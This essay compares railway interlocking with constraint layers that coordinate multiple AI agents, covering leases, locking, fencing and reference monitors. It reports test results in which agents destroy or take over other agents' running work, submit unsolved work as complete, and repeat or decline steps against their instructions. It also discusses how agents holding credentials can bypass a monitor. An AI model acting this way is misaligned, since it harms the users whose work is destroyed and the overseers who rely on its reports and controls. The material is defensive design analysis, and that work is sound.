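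**Refuse what is unknown.** LeaseGuard also refuses operations it does not recognise and targets it cannot identify. The obvious worry is that agents will get nothing done. Zhu and colleagues tested two small models on 60 conflicts, with several kinds of protection:

| Protection | Takeovers, Qwen3 0.6B | Tasks completed, Qwen3 0.6B | Takeovers, Granite 3.3 2B | Tasks completed, Granite 3.3 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
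| None | 83.3% | 98.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 0% | 15.0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 93.3% | 0% | 90.0% |

The fixed list failed because it was based only on the operation. Overwriting a file is harmless if nobody depends on it, but a list that bans overwriting bans the harmless cases too. This supports keeping a table of resources and their current holders.

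We can learn much less from it about refusing unknown operations, because in each case the models chose from a short menu of prepared operations and had little chance to invent one. In open-ended work, how much these refusals would hinder agents would depend on how often they need something outside the library. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that this happens mostly at the start, at least when the tasks resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues tested only one existing holder per resource, so they have not shown that their layer handles three claims on one card.

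Some harms would get past all three replies, such as those from edits that conflict in meaning. If one agent renames a function that another's new code calls, comparing their edits as text may find no overlap. Declaring the dependency would catch this, but only if somebody knew about it. Khan says that S-Bus does not guarantee that agents' outputs make sense together. When several agents wrote to one shared document, a language model judged the result contradictory in 100% of trials with S-Bus's protection and 85.6% without it. The protection preserved every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other. Without it, later writes erased some contributions. Having agents take turns is probably better for that kind of work.

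The other kind comes from accumulation. Suppose a company keeps three backups, and its rules let any agent delete an old one to free space as long as another copy exists. Three agents check at the same moment, each deletes a different backup, and none are left. A constraint layer could prevent this by treating "at least one backup" as a capacity and counting deletions against it, but this approach works only for harms that somebody has already thought of. Railway engineers have an advantage here because they need to rule out very few outcomes, while an agent with broad permissions can do damage in far more ways. Haxthausen and colleagues define safety for the Danish line as no collisions and no derailments, and every entry in the table exists to prevent one or the other.

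## How an interlocking sets, holds and releases a route

A conflict table is fixed, so it cannot show which routes are in use. The interlocking keeps that record and updates it as each route goes through a fixed series of stages. This example follows Route 1 at the passing station, which runs from line W over points P1 to platform track T1. Suppose P1 currently leads to T2 and the station's rules do not require an overlap. Train detection covers the approach to the signal on line W, the track over P1, and T1.

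### From the request to a green signal

When the signaller requests route 1, the interlocking checks that no other route has locked P1 or T1 and that P1 is free to move. If either check fails, the interlocking rejects the request or, on some railways, keeps it waiting. EULYNX (2023), a group of European infrastructure managers, uses the word "prepared" for a route requested while part of it is unavailable. In Australia, ARTC's *Common Signal Design Principles* (2015) forbids storing requests in the circuits that set the points, but allows it in a separate train control system. The standard gives no reason, but one danger is that a stored request could take effect after the signaller has forgotten it.

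If the checks succeed, the interlocking locks P1 and T1 for route 1 and commands P1 to move. From then on it refuses routes 2, 3, 7 and 8, although the train may still be several kilometres away.

A stone or a dead motor can keep P1 from moving when commanded, so ARTC requires detectors to confirm the position of both movable rails, and of the lock that holds them, before the signal can clear and for as long as it shows proceed. If the motor runs for more than three times its normal time, a timer cuts its power and the signal stays red.

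The interlocking also checks that the track over P1 and T1 is empty and then clears the signal. Once the train starts to pass, the signal goes back to red so that a second train cannot follow on the same permission.

| Stage | Signal on line W | P1 | T1 | Other routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Red | Free | Free | None |
| Request accepted | Red | Locked for route 1, moving | Locked for route 1 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |
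| P1 confirmed, track empty | Green | Locked for route 1 | Locked for route 1 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| Train passing the signal | Red | Locked, then occupied | Locked for route 1 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| Whole train in T1 | Red | Free | Occupied | 3, and 7 until the train has had time to stop |

### Why an empty track is not enough

An interlocking that had no locks and cleared a signal whenever the track beyond it was empty could send two trains into the same track. Suppose the signaller requests route 1 for a train from the west and, ten seconds later, route 3 for a train from the east. Both routes end in T1, which is empty at both moments because neither train has arrived. The points do not prevent the conflict either, since route 1 uses only P1 and route 3 uses only P2. Both signals would clear, and the trains would meet head-on in T1.

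A green signal commits track to a train that has not yet arrived, so the interlocking cannot rely on occupancy, which shows only where trains are now. It has to record the commitment as soon as it accepts the request. Two calendar assistants can both book the same free Thursday if they check only that the day is free and don't record the commitment when they accept a request.

Locks cannot replace detection, though. Somebody may have left wagons in T1 after an earlier movement, with no route set over them. The detection equipment would register their axles, but no lock would show that they were there.

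The interlocking must also keep the record after the signal returns to red. Engineers call this **route locking**. Once a train has entered a route, everything ahead of it stays locked until the train has cleared it or stopped safely. Without route locking, the signaller could move P1 in the few seconds between the train passing the signal and reaching the points. ARTC calls this protection route holding. The standard requires it between opposing signals wherever an occupied track section would be "insufficient" to keep both at stop.

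### When the signaller cancels a green signal

Signallers sometimes change their minds, for example when a more urgent train turns up. Cancelling route 1 puts the signal back to red, but the driver may already have seen green and be too close to stop.

Suppose the train is 500 metres from the signal at 100 km/h and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 770 metres, so it will pass the red signal after about 23 seconds at nearly 60 km/h. If cancelling had freed P1 at once, the signaller could have moved the points in front of the train or under it.

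**Approach locking** prevents this. The signal goes red immediately, but the route stays locked until the danger has passed. Transport for NSW's *Quick Release of Approach Locking* gives two ways to establish that: allowing the train enough time to stop, or proving that it is no longer approaching the signal.

ARTC's standard waiting time for a main signal is 240 seconds, counted from when the signal returns to stop. The train in the example would stop in 56 seconds, well within that time. Some low-speed signals need only 60 seconds. If detection shows that no train is approaching, the interlocking can free the route at once. If there is no detection on the approach, approach locking takes effect as soon as the signal shows proceed, whether or not a train is coming. Pachl says that railways following German principles always apply the full lock when the signal clears.

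The timer relies on an assumption about how trains brake and does not measure whether the train has stopped. ARTC tells designers to set a longer time where signals are further apart.

Approach locking can also end once the train has passed the signal. For a main signal, ARTC asks for the first two track sections beyond the signal to detect the train in sequence. One section would be weak evidence, because a broken wire also makes a section read as occupied. That false reading is safe when the interlocking is deciding whether to clear a signal, but if it were enough to end approach locking, it could release a route while a train was still approaching.

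### Freeing the track behind the train

Once the whole train is in T1, the interlocking can free P1. A second train can then enter T2 from the west while the first stands at the platform. Older systems free a whole route in one step, after the train has cleared all the points and reached its destination track. This makes no difference at the passing station, because route 1 has only one set of points. At a large station, a long train may take minutes to clear a route, and other trains could be using the points behind it, so interlockings there usually free each section separately.

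A section can read as clear while a train is still on it. A very short section could lie entirely between two axles of a long wagon. Pachl says any section that releases separately must therefore be longer than the greatest distance between neighbouring axles. Rust or dirt can also briefly break the contact between wheel and rail. ARTC does not let points move until their track sections have read as clear continuously for at least a second.

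**Sequential release**, which Pachl calls sequence locking, adds a check by freeing a section only after the one before it. EULYNX specifies a "correct occupancy sequence", in which neighbouring sections become occupied and then clear in the order a passing train would produce. A section that briefly reads as clear under the middle of a train does not fit this sequence, so it stays locked.

The drawback is that some track stays locked when it is free. For example, if a train stops partway and turns back, the sequence remains incomplete and leaves what EULYNX calls a residual route, which staff have to release by a special procedure.

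Overlaps need another timer, because the train never enters them if all goes well. If the station's rules require an overlap beyond T1, the interlocking keeps P2 locked until the train has probably stopped. ARTC calculates the delay from the length of the last track section, assuming a speed of 15 km/h for sections up to 200 metres and 25 km/h for longer ones, and rounds up to the next 15 seconds. If T1 is 600 metres long, a train at 25 km/h covers it in 86 seconds, so P2 stays locked for 90 seconds. The assumed speeds are low as a precaution, since they make the timer run longer.

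### Bars, relays and rules

In the earliest interlockings, as *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (2019) explains, connected levers mechanically locked one another, which is where the word "interlocking" comes from. To set route 1 in a lever frame, the signaller first pulls the lever for P1 and then the lever for the signal. The signal lever slides a bar into notches in the parts connected to other levers, which holds P1's lever in place and the lever for route 3's signal at stop. If the signaller has already pulled route 3's lever, its notch no longer lines up with the bar, so route 1's lever will not move. Because the same bar blocks the conflict in both directions, a one-sided entry like the misprint in Pachl's table would be hard to build into a lever frame.

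A frame of this kind responds only to the positions of its levers. It does not detect trains or show whether points at the end of a long rod moved. Pachl notes that important points often had a separate lock with its own lever to make up for this. Engineers later added electric locks that prevented a lever from moving while a train occupied a track section.

A relay is a switch that moves when current flows through an electromagnet and drops back when the current stops. A relay interlocking wires contacts in series, so current reaches the circuit that clears the signal only if every contact is closed. For route 1, one contact closes when detectors confirm P1, another when the track over P1 is empty, another when T1 is empty, and another when route 3 is not set.

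Relays can also record which routes are locked. The engineering website Railway Signalling Concepts describes a circuit in which the relay for a route carries current while the route is free. The relay loses current when the signaller sets the route and stays without it until the conditions for release are met. A power cut therefore has the same effect as locking the route.

In a computer interlocking, software does the same work. Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s, is still the main type of computer interlocking on British main lines. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how SSI runs in a continuous loop, reading the state of the equipment, computing the response and sending out commands. The core program is the same everywhere, but engineers write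 separate rules for each site.

Busard and colleagues print one of these rules from the Belgian station of Namêche. It handles a request for the route from signal CM to track 044:

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `*Q_R(CM_044)` | Use this rule when the signaller requests the route from CM to track 044. |
| `R_CM_044 xs` | Go on only if the route is not already set. |
| `P_01AM cfr`, and five similar tests | Go on only if all six sets of points are free to go to the right or already have that command. |
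| `U_IR(01AM) f`, and two similar tests | Go on only if three point locks are free. |
| `then R_CM_044 s` | Record the route as set. |
| `P_01AM cr`, and five similar commands | Command all six sets of points to the right. |
| `U_IR(01AM) l`, and two similar commands | Close the three locks. |

The rule does not include any other route. A conflicting route from signal KM to track 045 needs four of the same sets of points, so the locks on those points block it. The rule does not test for trains either; the interlocking does that later, when it checks whether signal CM can clear.

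The order of tests and commands matters. It also matters that SSI normally finishes one request before it starts another. If it could switch between two requests halfway through, both might pass the test for free locks before either had closed them, which would repeat the problem of the two trains in T1. A constraint layer for agents has to check and lock in a single step for the same reason.

A shorter rule frees each section of the route once the previous section is free and the section's own track circuit is clear. Sections are therefore freed in order, and some other rules depend on that order. Iliasov and colleagues explain that, where several sections lock the same points, an interlocking may test only the last section, because if that one is free, the earlier ones must be free too. The shortcut saved processing power when it was scarce, but it means that an engineer who alters the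 release rules could make points unsafe without touching the rule that moves them. This is one reason to check the whole set of rules by formal proof.

### Failing towards stop

Engineers also have to choose what each part will do when it fails. Electropedia's *wrong-side failure* (2017), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines the term as a signalling fault that leaves traffic less restricted than it should be. A signal stuck at green is an example. The opposite is a right-side failure, such as a signal stuck at red. Electropedia's *right-side failure* (2017) says that such a fault cannot endanger traffic.

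The aim of fail-safe design is to make nearly all failures right-side ones. The usual method is to make permission depend on something active, such as a flowing current, so that its absence means "stop" or "occupied". US federal rules call this the closed circuit principle, and eCFR's *Part 236* (1968) requires it for almost every control circuit that affects safety. Under the same rules, a broken rail must generally have the same effect on a track circuit as a train, and a failed lamp must not make a signal show a less restrictive indication than intended. The rules also ban a single white light as a signal at night, which is what a red lamp would show if it lost its coloured glass.

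The method works only for faults that interrupt the current. Rust on the rails can keep a train's axles from short-circuiting the track circuit, so the current continues to flow and the section reads as clear. The US rules require a track circuit to register a connection of 0.06 ohms between dry rails as a train, but they also state that rust, sand or grease can prevent this. Railways therefore add procedures, and Pachl says a typical rule requires at least one train a day to keep the rails clean. After a longer interval, the next driver has to proceed on sight unless somebody can check the track another way.

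Wrong-side failures can also go unnoticed. A signal stuck at red soon holds up a train and prompts a telephone call, but a track section that fails to register a train may give no sign of a fault. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warns in *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) that a signaller may notice such a fault only by looking at the right part of a display at the right time, and it therefore suspects that railways under-report these faults. Newer systems can raise an alarm when track sections change in an unexpected order.

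Computers made fail-safe design harder because a faulty memory cell can as easily read "free" as "locked". SSI has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output, and it disconnects any processor that the other two outvote. If messages from the processors stop, the trackside equipment automatically turns its signals red. After some power failures, SSI keeps all signals at stop until every train has had time to halt, then restarts. Voting can't catch an error in the rules, because all three processors would produce the same wrong output.

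All of this works because a stopped train is nearly always safer than a moving one. Exceptions, such as a train on fire in a tunnel, are rare enough that stopping trains is the right response to almost any fault. Aircraft designers have no equivalent, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

Even on a railway, stopping is safe mainly in the short term. The Office of Rail and Road says stopping causes delay, so most railways have procedures for moving trains while the equipment is out of order. These procedures rely on staff following instructions and communicating well, with few engineering controls as backup. Electropedia's claim that a right-side failure cannot create a hazard is therefore true only until people start working around the failure.

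Stopping is also the wrong response for some parts of the system. ARTC normally forbids points from moving while a train is on them, but if a train arrives when they are already moving, they must be able to finish, because points stuck halfway could derail it. AI agents will meet this problem more often than trains do. An agent can usually wait without harm before it starts moving a database, but if a constraint layer stops it halfway, the data may be left split between two places, with neither copy usable.

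## Granting and releasing claims among AI agents

Claims among AI agents need a cycle much like a railway route's, from request to release. The system's designer has to decide what agents claim and when, how long a claim lasts, who releases it, and what happens if the agent holding it stops running.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes about the simplest working cycle for claiming and releasing tasks. He had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, which turns C code into something a computer can run. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the shared project, and deleted the file when it had finished. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second agent choose another.

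Claiming tasks was enough while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, because their claims didn't cover the code itself. Carlini solved this by changing the tests so that each agent met different bugs. The claims also seem to have had no time limit, since Carlini mentions none. One Claude agent accidentally killed its own process, and if an agent did that while holding a claim, the claim file would stay until somebody deleted it.

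A claim on code can cover a whole file or a single function. Yang and colleagues point out that claiming whole files makes two agents take turns even when they are editing different functions, while claiming functions lets them work at the same time but takes more record-keeping.

How long a claim lasts matters at least as much. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents working on the same retail order, with some trying to cancel it and others trying to change its address. A pause between reading and writing represented the time a model spends planning. Without locks, the agents produced 4.97 conflicting results per run. Locking each tool call only reduced this to 4.91, because the lock was released as soon as an agent had read the order, leaving the order unprotected while the agent planned. Holding the lock for the whole job eliminated the conflicts but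 made the other agents wait.

### Two-phase locking

Two-phase locking is the standard database method for deciding how long to hold locks:

1. An agent locks each thing before reading or changing it. Several agents can share a read lock, but a write lock excludes everyone else.
2. The agent keeps all its locks until it has every lock it will need.
3. It can then start releasing them, but after the first release it cannot take any more.

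If no agent makes a new claim after releasing one, the outcome always matches one that the agents could have produced by running one at a time. Railway routes follow the same rule. The interlocking locks the whole route when it accepts the request, then releases track as the train moves along, without locking any more.

Two-phase locking would have prevented the faulty canary release, but it would have left both agents stuck until something cancelled one of them. Agent A would have taken a read lock on the list of services, and agent B a read lock on geo's image. B could not have added its canary to the list until A finished, and A could not have repaired geo until B finished.

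Taking every lock at the start, as a route does, prevents this kind of deadlock. The difficulty is that agents often don't know at the start what they will need. Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, compared several ways of handling this on six pairs of coding tasks:

| When agents claimed | Pairs that had to run in sequence | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| At the start, including changes they might not make | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
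| At the start for definite changes, at the first attempt for possible ones | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| No claims, every pair in sequence | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Nikolaev offers this only as a check that the software works. Two of the arms ran every pair in sequence and still differed by two passes, so chance could easily explain the other gaps. The trade-off is still plausible. Broad early claims reduce how much work agents can do in parallel, and late claims can fail when an agent is already halfway through its task.

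A designer also has to decide what happens to an action that cannot get its lock. In Khan's tests, locking before reading eliminated stale reads in all three types of work, but only by silently dropping every conflicting operation. An agent that doesn't know its action was dropped may take further steps that depend on it, so the system should at least notify the agent of a refusal.

### Optimistic control

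Optimistic control lets agents work without locks and looks for conflicts at the end:

1. Software records the version of everything an agent reads.
2. The agent prepares its change without touching anything shared.
3. When the agent is ready to write, the software checks that those versions are still current and, if so, makes the change in the same step.
4. If anything has changed, the software rejects the write and the agent starts again from fresh information.

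Yang and colleagues recommend this method where conflicts are rare, because an agent may reason for minutes and then have its work rejected. In trials with a real model, Mohammadi and colleagues found that it prevented every conflict but rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Railways have no equivalent, because once two trains have entered the same section, neither entry can be undone.

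Step 3 has to be a single step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 database operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone access, while a second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked first and wrote separately, 45.5% of 3,520 attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same number as with no check. Five of the eleven test conditions, also 45.5%, contained a harmful change, so the separate check apparently caught none of them. When the database made the check as part of the write, there were no unsafe writes under these conditions.

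The version number also has to come from the software. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

Version checks are also too strict, because any change can make them fail, even a new entry in an audit record. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the version check blocked 80% of the attempts in which the change was harmless. Checking only the stated conditions, such as whether a copy of the data had still passed validation, blocked none of these attempts, but it missed all five extra hazards that the researchers had deliberately left out of those conditions.

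### The AWS outage of October 2025

A check made too early helped cause a major failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. The programs involved were conventional automation, not AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened to DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

Other programs find DynamoDB through an address record in DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which machines the record should point to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. On the night of 19 October:

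1. An Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and started updating a list of addresses.
2. Unusual delays held it up while the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor applied the newest plan everywhere and started a clean-up to delete much older ones.
4. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote DynamoDB's record with its old plan.
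5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left the system unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They took just over two and a half hours to restore the record, and some other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon.

AWS already protected each update, so two Enactors could not garble a record by writing to it at once. But the earlier check could still go out of date before the write, much as a lock around each tool call did not protect the retail orders. If the software had compared the plans' ages in the same step as each write, it would have rejected the old plan. The clean-up had a separate flaw, because it deleted plans by age without first checking that no address was using them.

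An interlocking holds the conditions it has checked until the train has passed, so the points stay in place however long the train takes to arrive.

### Leases

Holding a claim until the work is finished creates a problem if the holder crashes, because nobody is left to release it. A lease solves this with a time limit:

1. The constraint layer grants a claim for a fixed period.
2. The holder renews it before the period ends.
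3. If no renewal arrives, the claim ends and another agent can take the resource.

In one test in *Nexus* (2026), a five-second lease renewed every two seconds stayed valid in all 240 checks, while an unrenewed one disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after it began. An agent that reasons for three minutes could not renew such a short lease with its own tool calls. The program running the agent would have to renew it, and a renewal would then show only that the program was still running, not that the agent was making progress.

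An expired lease does not prove that the holder has stopped. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists several ways an old holder can still cause trouble, including a paused process that wakes up after its lease has ended and a command sent before the deadline that arrives after it. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) requires the holder's authority to end no later than the period in which everyone else is excluded. That rule helps with the paused process, provided the process checks the time before acting. It does not help with the late command because, as *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes, expiry does not undo an action that has already been sent.

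The usual remedy is a **fencing number**, which goes up with every grant. If agent A holds grant 41 and stops renewing it, the layer gives grant 42 to agent B. When A resumes and sends a command marked 41, the server rejects it. Jarmak stresses that the resource itself, or a gateway directly in front of it, must make this check, because the scheduler may be wrong about which agent is still active. The idea goes back at least to Chubby, a lock service that Google described in 2006. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same mechanism for AI agents that share laboratory instruments, though nobody has implemented the design yet.

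Leases can also lapse in large numbers at once. During the AWS outage, the programs that managed customers' servers could not complete their regular checks, so their leases on healthy servers ran out. When DynamoDB returned, the programs had so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart some of the programs, and restoring all the leases took about three hours. AWS had cautiously chosen to make a lapsed lease block only new work from starting on a server, so programs already running there continued.

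### LeaseGuard

In LeaseGuard, the layer that Zhu and colleagues built to stop agents from taking resources by force, a lapsed lease has the opposite effect. Its record of each lease contains:

- the resource's standard name
- the task holding it, and the user or account behind that task
- the time the lease ends
- a test of whether the holder is healthy
- the kinds of sharing the holder can tolerate
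- whether taking the resource requires an explicit override
- a version number

Zhu and colleagues state the admission rule in symbols:

Admit(a, s, ℓ) ∧ Active(ℓ, s) ∧ H_A(s) ∧ Foreign(a, ℓ) ∧ ¬Override(a, ℓ) ⟹ H_A(Exec(a, s))

Here a is the proposed action, s is the current state of the system, ℓ is the lease, and H_A is true when the incumbent A is healthy. While the lease is active and A is healthy, the rule allows LeaseGuard to admit someone else's action without an override only if A is still healthy afterward.

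To meet this requirement, LeaseGuard has to predict how each action will affect the incumbent. It allows harmless actions, and it caps the resource use of actions that would slow the incumbent down. It refuses destructive actions and, where possible, offers an alternative such as another port or a temporary folder. If the incumbent fails its health test, LeaseGuard treats the lease as stale and lets the newcomer use the resource.

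The 60 test scenarios cover the five categories of conflict in ClashBench, with 12 in each. Zhu and colleagues ran them on both small models, Qwen3 and Granite, which makes 120 runs for each kind of protection:

| Protection | Unauthorised takeovers | Task completed | Task completed and incumbent unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
| Plain lock on each resource | 87.5% | 98.3% | 10.8% |
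| Prompt asking the agent to protect existing work | 73.3% | 95.0% | 21.7% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

Refusing destructive actions is enough to explain the fall in takeovers from 73.3% to 0%. The rise in safe completion from 21.7% to 91.7% depended heavily on the alternative actions LeaseGuard offered. It gave the model a second choice in 81 runs, and 73 of them then succeeded. Without those 73 successes, safe completion would have been about 31%. Agents given only a protective prompt had no second choice, so the comparison is partly between one attempt and two. Somebody also had to prepare the alternatives, which would be harder outside a benchmark with so few operations.

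The plain lock did no better than having no lock because the incumbent did not hold it. The lock only made requests go through one at a time. A new agent found it free, took it, and killed the incumbent, as it would have without a lock. The results are identical because Zhu and colleagues replayed the same model choices in both cases. The railway equivalent would be letting only one signaller at a time use the levers while keeping no record of which routes are set. The result is therefore no evidence against two-phase locking, in which the incumbent would have held its own lock for as long as it needed the resource.

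Zhu and colleagues also tested a healthy incumbent that missed a renewal, and LeaseGuard let the newcomer destroy it. The formula allows this because it places no requirement on the action once Active is false. LeaseGuard has a test that would have shown that the incumbent was alive, but it runs that test only while there is a lease.

A lease frees a resource when its holder stops renewing it, whereas a track circuit that loses its current shows the section as occupied. Waiting for proof that the holder has gone would be safer, but an agent that crashed without leaving any could then block the resource indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues suggest more reliable renewal, a health test before another agent takes over, or a trusted supervisor that reports whether the holder is alive. The health test seems the obvious place to start because LeaseGuard already has one, though a false report of failure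 would still leave a working job open to takeover. If the test gives no clear answer and the job is valuable, the newcomer should probably wait for a person to check.

An early version of LeaseGuard let an agent pass as a claim's holder by giving the holder's task name. The tested version also checks the account behind the task, and the agent must not be able to write that information itself.

### Knowing when an agent has finished

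An interlocking releases a section of track once the train is detected elsewhere. The train does not have to report that it has left, and such a report would not release the track. Carlini's agents, by contrast, deleted their own claims when they decided they were done.

Some resources have something like train detection. An operating system can report that a process has ended, that a port is free, or that a program has released a graphics card's memory. A constraint layer should use these signals where they exist. Otherwise, it can stop accepting actions under the old grant before it releases the claim, so that an agent that reported finishing too early cannot interfere later.

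An agent may submit work that is wrong. Jarmak reports that in 1,750 runs by four models, one model submitted work every time but solved the problem in only 44% of its runs. Jarmak therefore lets an agent's report mark a task only as ready for checking, and requires independent evidence to mark it complete. If the next agent will build on the result, it makes sense to keep the claim until that check is over.

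The hardest thing to detect is continued reliance on a resource. An agent may write a report program that uses a database column and then shut down. Every signal from the operating system would show that the agent had gone, but renaming the column would still break the program. A train, by contrast, leaves nothing behind that needs the points to stay where they are. Holding the agent's claim for as long as the program exists would prevent anyone from changing the column, so somebody has to record the dependency or run tests after each change instead.

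### Stopping halfway

Stopping the model itself is fairly easy. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates a running model's permission to publish output from the memory it occupies. When a user changes the instructions, the system withdraws the old run's permission immediately and recovers its memory later. In a replay of recorded interruptions to coding agents, it published no obsolete output.

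Actions on the outside world are another matter. A stopped train is nearly always in a safe state, but **agents have no state that is safe in general**. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails after the hotel booking has gone through, stopping there leaves the customer with a hotel room and no way to reach it. They treat actions differently according to whether software can undo them:

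- **Reversible actions**, such as booking a hotel, happen at once, and the software cancels them if the job fails. A cancellation fee may remain.
- **Bufferable actions**, such as editing a local file, stay in a private copy until the whole job is ready.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as sending an email, wait until everything else has succeeded.

Mohammadi and colleagues' tests included 500 emails that should not have gone out because the job had failed or been abandoned. A method that relied on undoing actions afterwards sent 400 of them, since it had no way to unsend an email. Holding the emails back stopped all 500. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool the wrong label, 300 went out, so this protection depends on correct labels. It also cannot fully handle a job with two irreversible actions, because the second may fail after the first has succeeded.

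Most agent systems offer much less. *Always-On Agents* found some way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

The worst case is probably a claim holder that crashes after acting but before recording the result. Its replacement may be unable to determine whether a payment went out. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), trying again is safe only if there is evidence that the action did not happen, if repeating it does no harm, or if the receiver discards duplicates. If none of these holds, the claim should stay locked until somebody finds out whether the action happened, even if the lease has expired. Railway staff have to make a similar check when an incomplete train movement leaves a route partly locked.

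An order to stop an agent should therefore block new actions immediately, but let the agent undo any action already under way or continue it to a safe stopping point. The agent has to keep its claim until it has done so, much as approach locking holds a route after the signaller cancels it. Railway engineers can use a timer because they know roughly how long a train takes to stop. For an agent, somebody has to work out the safe stopping points for each tool. In a database move, for example, one safe point is before copying starts, and another is after the new copy has passed its checks and every program has switched to it.

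## Enforcing a refusal whatever the agent intends

An interlocking cannot stop a driver from running past a red signal, and railways have dealt with this in two ways. A warning system sounds an alarm in the cab as the train approaches a red signal, but the driver can acknowledge the alarm and carry on. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. For the train in the approach-locking example, which needed about 770 metres to stop, the system would have to act at least that far before the signal.

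Limits on AI agents divide in the same way. Some are instructions that work only if the agent complies. Others hold something the agent needs, such as the password to a database, so the agent can do nothing in the database without going through them.

### Telling an agent and stopping it

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave an agent a project with ten steps, some of which depended on others. A simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and sometimes mentioned a finished step again without ordering a repeat. A run succeeded only if the agent did everything it should have done, the right number of times, and nothing else. Each figure below covers 128 runs:

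| What the agent received | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction at every turn, such as "already done" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| The instruction, plus a gate that refused violations | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated it. Instructions worked better, but in a related test Qwen3-235B obeyed only 94.8% of the instructions that mattered most, and each run contained several of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, obeyed all of them. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before replying, the difference between instructing and enforcing was not statistically significant. Advice may therefore be enough for a capable model doing simple work, but its reliability depends on the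 model.

The constraint layer is useful only if every action with an effect has to pass through it, a condition called **complete mediation**. In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. The idea came out of studies for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, including *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). A reference monitor must also resist tampering by the programs it controls, and it should be small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

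An agent with a database password in its own files can connect directly, without sending its request through the layer. It is safer for the layer to hold the password and add it to a request only after approving that request. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor for AI agents that can do this for web requests (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). They make no guarantee about actions that leave through a channel FORGE does not monitor.

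A lever frame needs almost nothing extra to achieve complete mediation, because the lever is the signaller's only means of clearing the signal. On a general-purpose server, an agent can change the same file in many ways. This is another reason to restrict agents to a library of tools, as Lyu and colleagues did on their Kubernetes cluster.

### What a refusal cannot achieve

Even a perfect gate has limits. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked them out in 2000 for any monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far, so any rule it enforces must meet three conditions:

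1. The monitor can judge each run by itself, without knowing what might have happened in other runs.
2. If the beginning of a run is unacceptable, every continuation is unacceptable too. The monitor cannot let a bad start pass in the hope that the run will end well.
3. Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable after a finite number of steps. In symbols, ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P(σ[..i]), where P(σ) means that run σ is acceptable and σ[..i] is its first i steps.

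Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether a read has happened, and once one has, it refuses every send.

A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the rule that nobody is denied a resource forever, because no finite record can prove a violation. If the rule instead sets a maximum wait of ten minutes, it becomes a safety property, because the record shows when the limit passed. Even then, a layer that can only refuse actions cannot enforce the limit, because there is no action to refuse when the time runs out. Schneider notes that such monitors cannot enforce some safety properties either. A monitor that can insert actions can enforce more, for example by ordering the current holder to give up the resource.

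Zhang and colleagues' results show the same limit in practice. Across ten sets of enforced runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed 68 times to complete a step it should have completed. In 35 cases the gate had wrongly recorded the step as blocked, and in 16 the agent entered the wrong code or order number. In the other 17, the gate signalled the agent to proceed and the agent declined. Better rules could fix the wrongly blocked steps, but blocking actions cannot make an agent take a step it declines.

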